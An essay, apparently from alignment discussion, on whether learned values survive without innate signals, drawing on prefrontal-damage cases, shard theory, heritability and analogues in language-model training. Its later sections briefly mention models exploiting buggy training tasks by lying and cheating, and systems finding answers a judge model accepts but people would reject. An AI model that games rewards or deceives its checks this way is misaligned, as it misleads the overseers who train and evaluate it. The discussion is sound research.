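The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is part of the learning system. Anderson, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old.

A car ran over the first patient when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but from the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family, lied constantly and attacked other people. She never expressed remorse, and when she had a baby at 18, she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The second patient had an operation at three months to remove a tumour from his right frontal lobe. His problems were mild in his early school years but became much worse after he left school. He too lied, stole and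 sometimes assaulted people. Both patients had normal intelligence and came from stable homes, and their brothers and sisters behaved normally.

Adults who suffer similar damage later in life often make terrible decisions, but they can usually still state moral rules and solve hypothetical social problems. Anderson's two patients could do neither, and they approached moral dilemmas much as ten-year-olds do, mainly by considering how to avoid punishment.

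The laboratory tests suggest that the two patients' innate signals had not failed. Both had normal skin-conductance responses to a sudden noise of 110 decibels, so at least one innate reaction was working. They then played a gambling game with several decks of cards, some of which gave large immediate wins but larger losses in the long run. After enough trials, most people begin to sweat slightly before they take a card from a bad deck. The two patients never developed this warning response, and they kept choosing the bad decks.

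In Byrnes's terms, the correction signal seems to have arrived, but the learned circuits couldn't use it to predict trouble. This suggests that the signals aren't enough on their own. A child can have innate reactions and a good home and still fail to acquire ordinary moral concern if the circuits that connect the two don't develop.

A loud noise is a crude test, however, and does not measure how these patients reacted to tears. Early damage to the cortex may also affect behaviour that looks innate. *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) recounts the case of J.P., whom Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton first described in 1948. When he was two or three, his family repeatedly found him more than a mile from home, with no fear of being lost. Surgeons later discovered that he had almost no right frontal lobe.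 Bowlby would have expected a child that young to want his mother. Either the damage had weakened that drive, or it had stopped J.P. from learning where safety was.

The 2009 study also examined seven patients who had suffered prefrontal damage between the prenatal period and the age of five. Six had severe social problems, and none of the three adults could live independently. Seven people with childhood damage elsewhere in the brain did not show the same profile. This suggests the first two cases were not chance findings, but the study is not a fully independent check, because two of the seven appear, from their ages and injuries, to be the patients from 1999, and the psychologist who rated everyone's behaviour knew the purpose of the study. The one child who was doing well had been injured at an older age than the other six. She was only nine, so problems could still have appeared later.

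### Acquiring a value and keeping it

Almost everyone described so far had unusual signals or circuits from birth or infancy. Their cases can show what a child needs in order to acquire a value, but the second premise is about keeping one. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare people who never had a signal with people who lost it later:

| When people need the signal | Signal missing from birth | Signal lost in adulthood |
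|---|---|---|
| Only to acquire the value | The value doesn't form | The value stays |
| Only to keep the value | The value forms but doesn't last | The value fades |
| For both | The value doesn't form | The value fades |
| For neither | The value forms | The value stays |

The closest human comparison is with people who have damage to the *ventromedial* prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. Bradley Taber-Thomas, Erik Asp and colleagues asked people with such damage what they would do in 50 imaginary situations. Some situations involved breaking a moral rule for selfish reasons, such as harming an annoying boss. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports that people damaged before the age of five approved of the most selfish acts, followed by those damaged during their school years. People damaged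 after the age of 30 rarely approved of them, much like healthy people.

This looks like the first row of the table, where a person needs something to acquire a value but not to keep it. Asp draws roughly that conclusion about basic moral rules. But the damage was to a learned circuit, so the study doesn't show what happens when an innate signal disappears. The groups were probably also small, since the same patient registry supplied only seven people for the 2009 study. Another problem, according to *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, is that distant parts of the brain may depend on this region for normal development. If so, early damage is worse partly because it affects more of the brain.

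Prefrontal damage also harms people who suffer it as adults. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, found that six patients with damage on both sides of the region were unusually willing to approve of harming one person for a greater good. Greene and Haidt (2002) remark that patients with adult damage are more likely to hurt themselves than other people. These patients keep their moral knowledge, and apparently much of their concern for others, but have trouble acting sensibly on what they know.

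There is very little evidence about what happens when a signal itself is lost. People with spinal cord injuries lose sensation from part of the body, and *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) cites a finding that they score lower than healthy people on empathic concern and on taking another person's perspective. The lost sensation may not explain these scores, because many of these patients also live with chronic pain, so they have too much of one innate signal as well as too little of others. The study found that chronic pain itself made people less inclined to help.

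An experiment with a placebo avoids this problem. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (2021), researchers gave 45 people a gel that they believed would relieve pain in the right hand. Painful stimuli then hurt less in that hand than in the left. The researchers had predicted that people would also feel less empathy for injuries to other people's right hands, but found no such difference. This suggests that empathy doesn't depend on how strong the matching pain signal is at the time. The gel only dulled pain in one hand for a short while, though, and a value like empathy might still fade if the signal stayed weak for years.

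There is fairly good evidence, mainly from psychopathy, that innate signals help people acquire concern for others. The evidence also shows that one signal can partly replace another, and that signals have little effect without working circuits to learn from them. The second premise, that people need the signals to keep a value, is much less certain.

An animal experiment could settle the question better than any of these studies. Rats will often learn to free a trapped companion. Suppose researchers could switch off whatever innate signal a companion's distress produces in a rat, for weeks at a time. They would switch it off in one group before the rats had ever seen another rat in trouble, and in a second group only after the rats had learned to help. A third group would keep the signal throughout.

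If the first group never learned to help, that would mean rats need the signal to acquire the habit. If the second group gradually stopped helping, that would mean they also need it to keep the habit. The researchers could then change the situation so that the old cues no longer worked, for example by using a trap that looked, sounded and opened differently. If rats in the second group still freed companions from the old trap but not from the new one, their learned value would have lasted only as long as their concepts stayed the same. If they freed companions from both traps about as readily as the third group did, the value would have survived the change without its signal, and the second premise would be wrong about rats.

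## Whether learned values can persist without a fixed signal

Without an experiment like that, the case against the second premise rests mostly on theories about where human values come from. In several of these theories, a learned value can outlast the signal that created it. The theories differ on almost everything else, and some of the arguments for them also support the objection.

### Turner's argument about the genome

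In 2022, Alex Turner argued that innate circuits can't react directly to most of the things people care about. He began with the example of an AI developer who wants to build a system that values trees. The system will learn a concept of a tree, but before training starts, the developer doesn't know which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. So the developer can't write a program in advance that will look inside the trained network and count the trees it believes exist.

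Turner thinks the human genome faces the same problem with a concept such as death. His argument has four steps:

1. People learn abstract concepts during their lives, and the neurons that store a given concept differ from person to person.
2. To make people react to such a concept directly, the genome would have to specify a circuit that finds it in a brain that has already done its learning.
3. This looks about as hard as the developer's problem, which nobody knows how to solve.
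4. So the genome probably doesn't do it. It must influence values through simpler means, such as the senses, the reward circuitry and the general set-up of learning.

Sensory signals enter the brain at predictable places, so Turner is willing to suppose that a genome could connect a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina and have it release reward. He doubts that a genome could build a detector for the thought of one's family, or for the suspicion that somebody is running a scam.

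Turner's list of things that the genome can't detect includes ontological change. Suppose someone who loves her dog learns that animals are made of cells. According to Turner, no inherited circuit can detect that her ontology has grown and then run a routine that keeps her love attached to the dog. He doesn't see how anyone would begin to write such a routine for a large AI system, and he thinks it would have been just as hard for evolution to produce one.

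Turner argues that a circuit could not rely on finding concepts in roughly the same place in everyone. The brains of people blind from birth are organised quite differently, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it. Yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does.

Turner presents his conclusion as one side of a trilemma. At least one of these must be true:

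- The genome has a way of finding learned concepts, and AI developers could use something like it.
- The genome has a way of finding them that AI developers can't copy.
- The genome can't directly reach most of the concepts that matter to people.

He thinks the third is by far the most likely. At first he gave less than a 4% chance that the genome reaches several interesting kinds of thought. He raised this to about 8% after talking with another researcher, Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%, partly because of an old dispute about whether chicks' pecking is innate. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz said it was, but a critic pointed to research that had traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg.

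If Turner is right, evolution did not give children special machinery for coping with ontological change, and whatever lets them cope must be fairly simple. But his argument does not refute the first premise of the objection. Turner allows for an innate signal that works through the senses, and Byrnes's learned predictors were designed to deal with the same difficulty. Turner has said he knows of no disagreement with Byrnes about neuroscience. They differ mainly in emphasis, and the important question is what happens to a value after the signal has shaped it.

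### Stored examples and older circuits

One critic of Turner's argument thought that the genome could locate a concept in the brain by using examples. In a deliberately crude illustration, the genome stores about ten pictures of trees, and once the brain has developed, a genetically specified circuit connects to whichever neuron responds most strongly to all ten. This requires neither a definition of a tree nor the neuron's location in advance. A more realistic version would store constraints instead of pictures. For example, death tends to follow serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. No single constraint is precise, but together they might single out one concept.

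This proposal could also explain value continuity. The connection would go out of date when the person's concepts changed, unless the brain could repeat the search. Each time the child revised her idea of sadness, her brain would look for the new concept that best fitted the old cases. The stored examples would then serve the same purpose as de Blanc's map φ, which translates a new ontology into an old one. The critic described adult moral thinking in similar terms. People whose world view has changed go back to cases they feel sure about and look for something in the new view that covers them. This usually works, but it fails for some people who decide that physics has disproved free will.

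The critic accepted the second option of the trilemma. Examples might pick out the right concept in a human brain but not in a much more powerful mind, whose concepts could be far stranger.

A defender of Turner's view replied that children often have to learn from adults that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If an aversion to death had evolved, we would expect it to appear as soon as the child had the concept. People can also work out that death is bad from what they already want. Most of us would hate to have an arm turned into a balloon animal, and nobody thinks we evolved an aversion to that.

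This is a good reply about death, but death is an unusually easy case because it prevents almost everything a person might want. The same reasoning doesn't explain why a child should mind that her friend is sad.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks Turner's argument starts in the wrong place. Animals were finding food, avoiding danger and reproducing long before there was a cortex, so evolution had already built complicated control circuits for all of these. When it later added a powerful learning system, it only had to connect the new system to the old circuits. Kulveit thinks it did this mainly through *interoception*, the sense of what is happening inside the body.

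Hunger is the simplest example. Older circuits detect whether the body needs food, and the learning system receives the result as a feeling. Evolution in effect sets a target of not being hungry, and the learning system then learns whatever concepts help it reach that target, including bread, shops and money. No innate mechanism has to locate the concept of a shop. As evidence that the learning system and the older circuits are connected, Kulveit points out that just imagining a threatening person with a weapon sets off some of the body's fear response, which anyone can check.

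Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits, but he asked whether anyone knows that they give the genome access to abstract ideas. He also couldn't see how a bodily variable makes love for one's family easier to specify. That is a fair question for Kulveit, because his best examples are hunger, fear and sex. Byrnes tries to answer it with a speculative circuit for compassion.

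On Kulveit's account, a change of concepts is not especially dangerous for values. The new concepts still have to predict the same bodily states, so the learning system connects them to the old circuits as it learns them. But continuity then depends on circuits that stay the same, as the objection claims. His reply to Turner is therefore one of the better arguments for the second premise.

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell agrees that innate circuits guide learned ones, but thinks this guidance can end. In what he calls "proxy matching", a simple innate detector picks out roughly the right learned circuit during a sensitive period, and the learned circuit then takes over. His main example is imprinting, where a young bird's detailed knowledge of its parents replaces a crude detector of large moving things. He extends the idea to attraction, jealousy and empathy, with much less evidence.

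### Shard theory

Turner and Pope's own explanation of human values is called *shard theory*. It holds that the brain starts with a few simple innate rewards. Whenever a reward arrives, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, making them more likely to recur in similar situations. Over time this produces many separate influences on the person's decisions, each active in certain circumstances. Turner and Pope call these influences "shards" and think human values are made of them.

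*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives friendship as an example. When someone sees a friend smile, her reward circuitry activates, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After this happens enough times, she has a friendship shard, which pushes her towards friendly plans when she can make them.

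Turner and Pope's main example, which *shard theory is it true for humans* retells, is a baby who likes juice. At first the baby only grabs at a pouch within reach. Later he learns to move around to find one, and then to keep track of where a pouch might be when he can't see it. His juice shard now responds to his beliefs about the world as well as to the sight of juice. When he considers what to do, it makes him more likely to choose plans that he expects to end in juice, while other shards favor other things. Turner compares most shards to a thermostat or a bacterium, and doesn't imagine them as little people with their own opinions.

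In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope says that values influence both which plans a person thinks of and how she ranks them. Someone who wonders how to get her mother out of a burning house will think of firefighters and won't consider an explosion that throws the body clear, although that would also get her mother out. A value that has shaped both processes is part of how the person thinks, so she doesn't need to consult a reward each time she uses it.

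A shard might persist by itself because people make choices using the values they already have. A child who values her friend chooses plans that she expects to be good for the friend, whether or not they will bring her the most reward. If someone offered to change what she cares about, she would judge the offer by what she cares about now. Pope says in the AXRP interview that people want to go on being good, but would not mind a pill that made JavaScript their best programming language instead of Python.

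He has also described how existing values might restrain a new one. Suppose someone has ordinary scruples about stealing and killing, but can't use them to decide which charity deserves her money. She looks for a principle that would help and considers classical utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much happiness as possible. She can use it to choose a charity, but it also has implications for stealing and killing, so she tests it on those cases. If it conflicts with her scruples, she can alter it, restrict it to questions about charity or give it up.

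Supporters of shard theory also point out that hardly anyone wants to wire electrodes into the reward centres of their own brain, even though people know it might be the most intense pleasure available. This would be puzzling if people simply pursued reward. It makes sense if they pursue the things they learned to care about through reward, such as their friends' wellbeing, which an electrode would not improve.

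Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, doubts that learned values resist reward as well as this suggests. Some people become addicted to fentanyl, and in modern consumer society billions of people buy smaller ways of exploiting their own reward systems. He thinks a theory of human values has to explain why people often give in as well as why they sometimes resist. Byrnes adds that adults can't rewrite their own brainstems and mostly aren't trying to keep their values from drifting. The reward circuitry continues to reshape a person's values, however attached she is to them.

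Pope accepts that this supervision is permanent, telling AXRP that human reward circuitry oversees our thinking "throughout our entire lifetimes" and that it would be absurd for it to start only after childhood. This matters for the second premise because the people who turn down the electrode still have all their ordinary rewards. Their choice shows that a value can lead someone to refuse a reward on a particular occasion, but not that the value would last for years if the reward behind it stopped.

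### Old and new ontologies side by side

Shard theory has a separate explanation of why ontological change does so little damage. Pope thinks that a person has many overlapping ontologies and uses whichever suits the situation, rather than a single one that she replaces when she learns something fundamental. For example, a student of quantum mechanics learns to think in terms of quantum fields and does so in physics problems, but she goes on thinking of her brother as a person because no other way of thinking of him would be useful in everyday life.

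If this is right, the problem that de Blanc described for an idealised agent rarely comes up for people. His agent loses the concepts in which its goal was written, whereas the student keeps the concepts her values refer to. Pope also thinks that children constantly switch between slightly different ways of seeing the same thing, so their values come to work across several ontologies long before anyone tells them about cells. He doesn't think evolution did anything special to produce this ability, and he expects many kinds of learning system to have it.

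Pope is describing case C of the earlier worked example, in which the old concept stayed active. The child's concern therefore survived, but so did the mistakes about fake and hidden tears.

A small change to the example shows how an old concept might pass its value to a new one. Suppose the child makes a separate prediction in each ontology, and the old prediction trains the new one whenever both apply. "Crying" has a weight of −1. Each time she meets a friend who is crying and really sad, the weight on "really sad" moves halfway towards −1, from 0 to −0.5, then −0.75, then −0.875. An innate signal produced the same numbers in case B, but here there is no signal. Because the new concept now has its own weight, she will also care about a sad friend who hides her tears.

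But the old concept does not distinguish real tears from fake ones. When the cousin pretends to cry, it also trains "pretending" towards −1. The value has persisted with its mistake, and the child needs something else to correct the mistake, such as an innate signal that responds differently to pretence, her other values, or an adult who explains.

Pope's explanation works best for his own examples. People who learn physics and cell biology gain new ways to think about very small things but keep their everyday idea of a person. The changes of early childhood may be different. A child who has learned that people can hide their feelings stops treating crying and sadness as the same thing, in the very situations where her concern used to depend on that idea. Pope could answer that the old idea fades gradually, which would leave time for a transfer like the one above. Whether children's early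 concepts last long enough for that is a question for developmental psychology.

A commenter who mostly agreed with Pope noted that adults sometimes go through something much like an ontological crisis, and suggested that they recover by working out which of their goals are more fundamental. The commenter thought these might be the goals closest to what evolution supplied. If so, learned values fail in the hardest cases, and innate drives help to rebuild them.

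### Values that live in language and culture

Someone might give a tenth of her income to prevent malaria in a country she will never visit, believing that a stranger's child there matters as much as a child in her own street. It is hard to find an innate drive that would give her this belief. Sympathy could explain why a sick child upsets her, and on Byrnes's theory it extends to people who are far away. But the innate signals he describes favour friends and are strongest when a lot seems to be at stake, and none of them contains the principle that everyone counts equally.

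Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks that human values are mainly concepts people absorb from their culture, largely through language, and that they are only loosely connected to innate drives. He notes that utilitarianism took people thousands of years to invent, that almost nobody can feel its demands instinctively, and that few people live by it. This history makes much more sense if utilitarianism is an idea people developed than if it expresses an innate drive.

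In Millidge's explanation, basic rewards are very uneven. Hunger and cold produce strong signals, but a person who is warm and well fed gets little guidance from them. She still has to decide what to do, so she falls back on her sense of what someone like her *should* do. She acquired that sense in the same way as the rest of her knowledge, by learning to predict a world full of people who praised, blamed and explained.

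These concepts can then motivate a person in two ways. First, she can make plans that fit the description of a good action, much as she might plan a meal that fits the description of a birthday dinner. Second, the cortex sends signals to the regions that produce dopamine, so a learned concept can influence the reward that the brain uses to train itself. Millidge thinks this partly explains why a photograph of a snake doesn't frighten most people. The cortex identifies it as only a picture and suppresses the cruder fear response.

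He adds that concepts which often occur together come to share their emotional colouring. In his view, this is how propaganda works and why people's opinions on unrelated political questions tend to come in sets. It would also help a value survive a change of concepts. When people teach the child that her friend can be sad without crying, they speak about hidden sadness in a concerned voice, so the new concept has that emotional colouring from the start.

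Millidge warns that his theory is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. Byrnes's main criticism is that it leaves out the social drives. A person who is warm and well fed still wants other people to think well of her, and Byrnes counts this as a basic reward, like food. Millidge accepts that status is directly rewarding, but replies that what earns it depends on the culture, so one drive can support very different values. The donor fits either account, since she may have taken her principle from a book and kept to it partly because her friends admire it.

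In the same exchange, Byrnes, whose work does most to support the objection, makes a concession that matters for the second premise. He suspects that social drives, together with his circumstances, originally taught him to value integrity. But he says that the value is now "installed" in him, and that he feels some motivation to act with integrity even when he is certain that nobody will find out. This is only his impression of himself, and it doesn't show that the motivation would last without any social reward.

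Kulveit has a different worry about values that people take from language. Ideas spread because they are good at spreading, and they may not be good for the people who hold them. He gives the example of a compassionate person who learns an elaborate theory of how to help and concludes that the best way is to recruit more believers.

Culture can keep a person's values steady for a lifetime or change them within a few years. Millidge lists conversation, social pressure and reading among the things that can alter people's values, sometimes dramatically. If he is right, children keep many of their values through ontological change because the adults around them hold those values too. The adults' influence would be an alternative to the fixed innate signal, but still a source of stability outside the child's own learning.

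### Are values heritable?

Miller also objects more generally to shard theory, which he considers close to the old view of the mind as a *blank slate* filled in by experience. He thinks Turner's argument about the genome is based on a misunderstanding of how evolution works. A genome contains a recipe for development, and it spreads if that recipe tends to produce animals that stay alive. It doesn't need access to the concept of death in an adult brain, any more than it needs access to an adult spine.

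Turner agrees that evolution selected people who avoid dying and who favour their own group. His claim is about what the genome can specify. Another participant in the discussion compared blinking with the desire for dollar bills. Babies can blink at birth, and evolution could have specified that circuit fairly directly. Nobody is born wanting dollar bills, so if that desire runs in families, genes must influence it through a lot of learning.

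Miller's empirical case comes from behaviour genetics. *Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in some population that goes with differences in their genes:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance

Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and over 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family usually made very little difference. For the five main personality traits, which he thinks partly reflect what a person finds rewarding, heritability is about 0.4. He reports that political, religious and moral attitudes are also moderately heritable, although he agreed at the time that there were not yet good studies linking them to particular genetic variants.

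Pope was surprised that anyone took shard theory for a blank-slate view. He guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He and Turner argue that a trait can be heritable without being hard-coded. Mathematical ability is heritable, for example, but people can't have evolved specifically to do algebra. Genes may instead affect how quickly some part of the brain learns, or how rewarding a person finds company, risk or novelty. Pope thinks the domestication of foxes suggests that reward circuitry varies a good deal between individuals.

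Heritability does not measure how hard-coded a trait is. Genes give nearly everyone two feet, and people who have fewer have usually had an accident. Almost none of the variation in the number of feet is therefore genetic, so its heritability is close to zero.

Miller also argues that shard theory gets the effect of age wrong. If genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience shapes the rest, heritability ought to fall as people grow up. Instead it often rises. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Intelligence isn't a value, but one study found that the heritability of helpful and considerate behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven. The heritability of personality, however, declines slightly with age.

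Heritability can rise in this way without genes having larger effects. If the genetic variance is 1 and the environmental variance is 4, heritability is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the environmental variance then shrinks to 0.25 while the genetic variance stays at 1, heritability rises to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

Byrnes explains why this might happen to values. He imagines a girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but who never comes across any in her sheltered childhood. By adulthood she has met more people and read more books, and has found the ideas that suit her. People with similar innate rewards gradually drift towards similar ways of living, so genetic differences explain more of the variation in values as the effects of childhood circumstances fade.

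This defends shard theory against Miller, but it also supports the objection. For Alice's values to drift, her innate rewards must still be shaping them in her twenties. If early learning had created values that then maintained themselves, we would expect the accidents of her upbringing to have a more lasting effect. The evidence suggests that innate rewards continue to shape people's values well after childhood, but it is weak, because there are few studies of values at different ages and because genes could also act later in life by some other route.

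Miller's evidence bears much less on Millidge's theory. Twin studies usually compare people within one culture. If everyone in a country learns that slavery is wrong, that belief can't explain any of the differences between them, no matter how much the culture shaped it. Society could therefore have a very large effect on people's values even if family has a small one.

### If the signal stopped in adulthood

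These theories would make different predictions about an adult who lost the innate signal behind one of her values but kept everything else. Suppose a woman who has cared about her friends all her life stops receiving any innate signal from their distress. The predictions below are inferences from each theory, since its proponents have mostly written about how values form.

| Theory | Soon after the signal stops | If she later comes to see people in new terms |
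|---|---|---|
| Innate signals maintain values (the objection) | Her concern starts to fade | It doesn't form again around the new concepts |
| Stored examples connect an innate reaction to a concept | The reaction stops at once | The brain may find the new concept, but has no reaction to connect to it |
| Learning serves older bodily circuits (Kulveit) | Her concern loses much of its force | The new concepts have no bodily state to predict |
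| An innate proxy hands over to a learned circuit (Cannell) | Little changes | Her concern may be lost, because the proxy can't guide it a second time |
| Shard theory | Her concern continues, at least in familiar situations | It continues if the old concepts stay in use beside the new ones |
| Values live in language and culture (Millidge) | Her concern continues, perhaps with less feeling | It continues if the people around her apply it to the new concepts |

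Miller's position doesn't yield a clear prediction. He thinks genes shape the whole brain, including the cortex, so losing one signal might not matter much. But heritability measures differences between people, so it can't show what would happen to one person whose circuits changed.

Shard theory's prediction depends on how the brain responds when an expected reward doesn't come. In CHAI's example, learning happens when the friend smiles and a reward arrives. If a missing reward causes no learning, the friendship shard stays as it was. But if the brain learns from prediction errors, a missing reward will weaken whatever led the brain to expect it. The woman's concern would then fade unless something protected it. Other rewards, such as her friends' gratitude, might do so, or she might deliberately hold on to it because she still wants to be a good friend.

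We would therefore learn little if she still cared about her friends a month later, because Cannell, Millidge and the shard theorists would all expect it, and the objection allows for a slow decline. The theories' predictions differ more clearly after several years and a real change in how she understands other people. Even then, her friends and family would have been reminding her how a decent person behaves, so it would be hard to tell how much of her concern was still her own.

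## What AI training has in place of innate drives

Researchers can train a language model to behave well, remove the training signals that taught it to, and then train it on something else to see whether the good behavior lasts. Nobody can do a similar experiment on a person, which would mean switching off an adult's sympathy and following her for ten years to see whether she still cares about her friends.

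These experiments bear on the objection's third premise, that AI systems have no counterpart to innate signals. A full counterpart would meet three requirements: the rule that produces the signal stays the same as the system's concepts change, the rule is not defined in terms of those concepts, and the signal continues for as long as the system learns. Pain comes close to meeting all three. On Byrnes's model, sympathy only partly meets the second, because one input to its rule is the child's learned idea of other people's feelings.

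### The pretraining loss

Each time a language model predicts the next word of a text in pretraining (strictly the next *token*, which may be only part of a word), the training program computes a *loss*:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The program adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. This rule never changes and contains no concepts, so it is at least as rigid as any drive. But it doesn't favour kindness over cruelty, because the loss for a given probability is the same whether the next word is "hug" or "kick".

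Even so, Byrnes thinks pretraining is the main reason current models behave decently. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that it turns observations directly into behaviour. Training on what a person wrote in some context makes the model more likely to write the same thing there. By contrast, a person who sees Ahmed queue up and come away with ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if she wants some or wants to be like Ahmed. A pretrained model copies without any such motive. Most kindness in human writing doesn't conceal a plot, so Byrnes expects the same of most kindness that a model copies.

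He attributes about 99% of a current model's skilled behaviour to imitation, and illustrates this with invented figures for a difficult proof. An untrained model would produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning with automatic checking to 30%. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten by which the probability rises. Even if pretraining makes nearly all of a model's behaviour possible, later training still decides much of what users see, since in this example it raises their chance of getting the proof from one in a thousand to almost one in three.

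The pretraining loss no longer affects a model once training is finished. Developers use the same loss again in *supervised fine-tuning*, where they train the model to reproduce example answers, and the model learns whatever those answers contain.

### Reward models and written constitutions

After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning to shape behaviour. The reward may come from a reward model trained to imitate people's judgements, or from another language model that scores outputs against a written document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution.

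A reward model usually stays the same during a training run, so its rule doesn't change when the system in training forms a new concept. But the rule is made of learned concepts. When a constitution mentions harm, the judging model applies the meaning of the word that it learned from text. The innate rule about sweet food doesn't depend on learned concepts because it starts from receptors on the tongue.

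Beren Millidge, who posts online as beren, explains the difficulty by comparing it with chess. The rules of chess determine who has won, so a program can train against them indefinitely. When a language model judges the answers, the system in training may find some that the model accepts but a person would reject. People could catch these, but their time is scarce and expensive.

Written rules have the advantage of being more detailed than drives. A comment on *Sharp left turn discourse* compares these rules with the "specification" evolution gave humans, which consists of basic desires for things like food and comfort. A written rule can refer to fraud or medical privacy, which no drive does, but only by using concepts that the AI has to learn.

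Automatic checks are the rewards in current training that most resemble a drive. A program that runs tests on computer code, or verifies a formal proof, gives the same result whatever the system believes about the world. However, it rewards only success at the task. Byrnes worries that such rewards favour success by any available means, and notes that some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by lying and cheating.

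### The penalty for straying from the starting model

Developers often add a penalty to the reward to stop the model from changing too much:

objective = reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The *KL divergence* measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how much weight this distance gets. One common form is the sum of p_new × ln(p_new / p_old) over the possible replies.

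Suppose a user is upset and the model has only two possible replies, one comforting and one dismissive. The starting model gives the comforting reply with probability 0.9, and training lowers this to 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51. If the starting model instead gives the comforting reply with probability 0.1, and training raises this to 0.5, the divergence is again about 0.51, so the penalty is the same whether training makes the model's behavior worse or better.

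The penalty's formula uses only probabilities and stays fixed as long as the starting model does. But the starting model's probabilities reflect its old concepts, so the penalty also protects the mistakes in them, as the old idea of crying did in case C of the earlier worked example.

Byrnes adds in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that this kind of penalty keeps behaviour from changing, whereas he is concerned with desires. For example, he wants to visit Paris but has never been, so his behaviour hasn't yet shown that desire. He accepts that the distinction is less clear for language models than for the brain-like systems he studies.

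### Frozen weights

Developers usually stop changing a model's weights when they release it. Given the same input, the model will compute the same probabilities next year as it does today. The values and concepts in its weights are both fixed, so the stability of its values isn't evidence that values can survive a change in concepts. The same would be true of a child who stopped learning at three.

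A released model can take in new ideas from the text of a conversation, and these may affect what it does. They disappear when the conversation ends unless an outside system stores them.

If developers also train new models with much the same constitution, and each new model's values resemble the old one's, this is like case B, where the source of a value persists and produces the value again. Here the developers hold the source, and a model has no access to it unless they choose to train that model again.

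| Candidate | Does its rule stay fixed? | Is the rule independent of learned concepts? | Does it still act after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Yes | Yes, but it favours no particular values | No |
| Reward model or constitution | Usually within a training run | No | No |
| Automatic check | Yes | Largely, but it rewards only success at the task | No |
| Penalty for straying | Yes, for a given starting model | The formula is, but the old model's probabilities aren't | No |
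| Frozen weights | Yes, until developers change them | No, they contain the concepts | Yes, but they correct nothing |

No row combines all three properties with a preference for treating people well. In that sense, the third premise is correct about current language models. It is less clear whether they need such a signal, since a system might learn enough in training to manage without one.

### Byrnes on the concept of human flourishing

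Byrnes argues that a learned concept isn't enough. The argument is about a future AI with brain-like learning, whose programmers find the concept "human flourishing" inside it and make the AI strongly desire it. They then limit further changes to the AI's desires so that it can't learn to exploit faults in its reward.

However, the AI keeps learning about the world, and a concept like flourishing is a loose bundle of associations that shifts as it learns. The associations agree in ordinary cases, but in strange ones an action fits some of them well and others badly. As a fairly mild example, Byrnes asks whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith would be consistent with a different concept, "corrigibility", which is roughly an AI's willingness to leave people in control. New technology could produce much odder cases.

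A person in this position can keep consulting her innate social reactions until she reaches a view. Byrnes doesn't know what the AI would do, because that depends on the code. He suggests that it might be indifferent, as in case A, form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because of an illusion. Many words partly mean "good" or "bad". For example, "firm" and "obstinate" can describe the same behaviour, and the choice between them mostly shows whether the speaker approves. "Flourishing" largely means that things are going well, so when you ask whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, you consult your own reactions to see whether it seems good. The concept therefore seems to apply sensibly to any situation, when in fact much of the judgement comes from your feelings. An AI that had learned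 the concept from examples could only compare the new situation with what it had learned, and he expects it to make mistakes that would look surprisingly blatant to us.

Some of his colleagues hope to avoid this by finding concepts precise enough to apply without ambiguity in any future. He doesn't think the idea is obviously hopeless, but he knows of no concept that is precise, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful against other, more dangerous AIs.

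Researchers disagree about how bad the mistakes would be. Some expect catastrophe, and others expect an AI that goes wrong gradually or brings about a good future that could have been much better. Byrnes leans towards blatant failure, but calls this view "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it."

### Intuitions that come from training

In the comments, beren (the reader who raised the history of slavery) questioned whether an AI would have nothing to consult. He pointed out that models like Claude Opus can already use moral intuitions to reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar situations. He suggested that these intuitions come from similar situations in the pretraining text, people's discussions of morality, and later training based on Claude's constitution. They might be worse than human social instincts, but he saw no clear reason to think they had to be. He would even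 prefer a ruler with Claude Opus's morality to a randomly chosen human.

Byrnes had anticipated part of this in a footnote to his essay. He expected readers to object that a language model gives sensible answers about whether a science-fiction scenario counts as flourishing. He answered that such scenarios aren't new to the model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. A truly new case would be as foreign to the model as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

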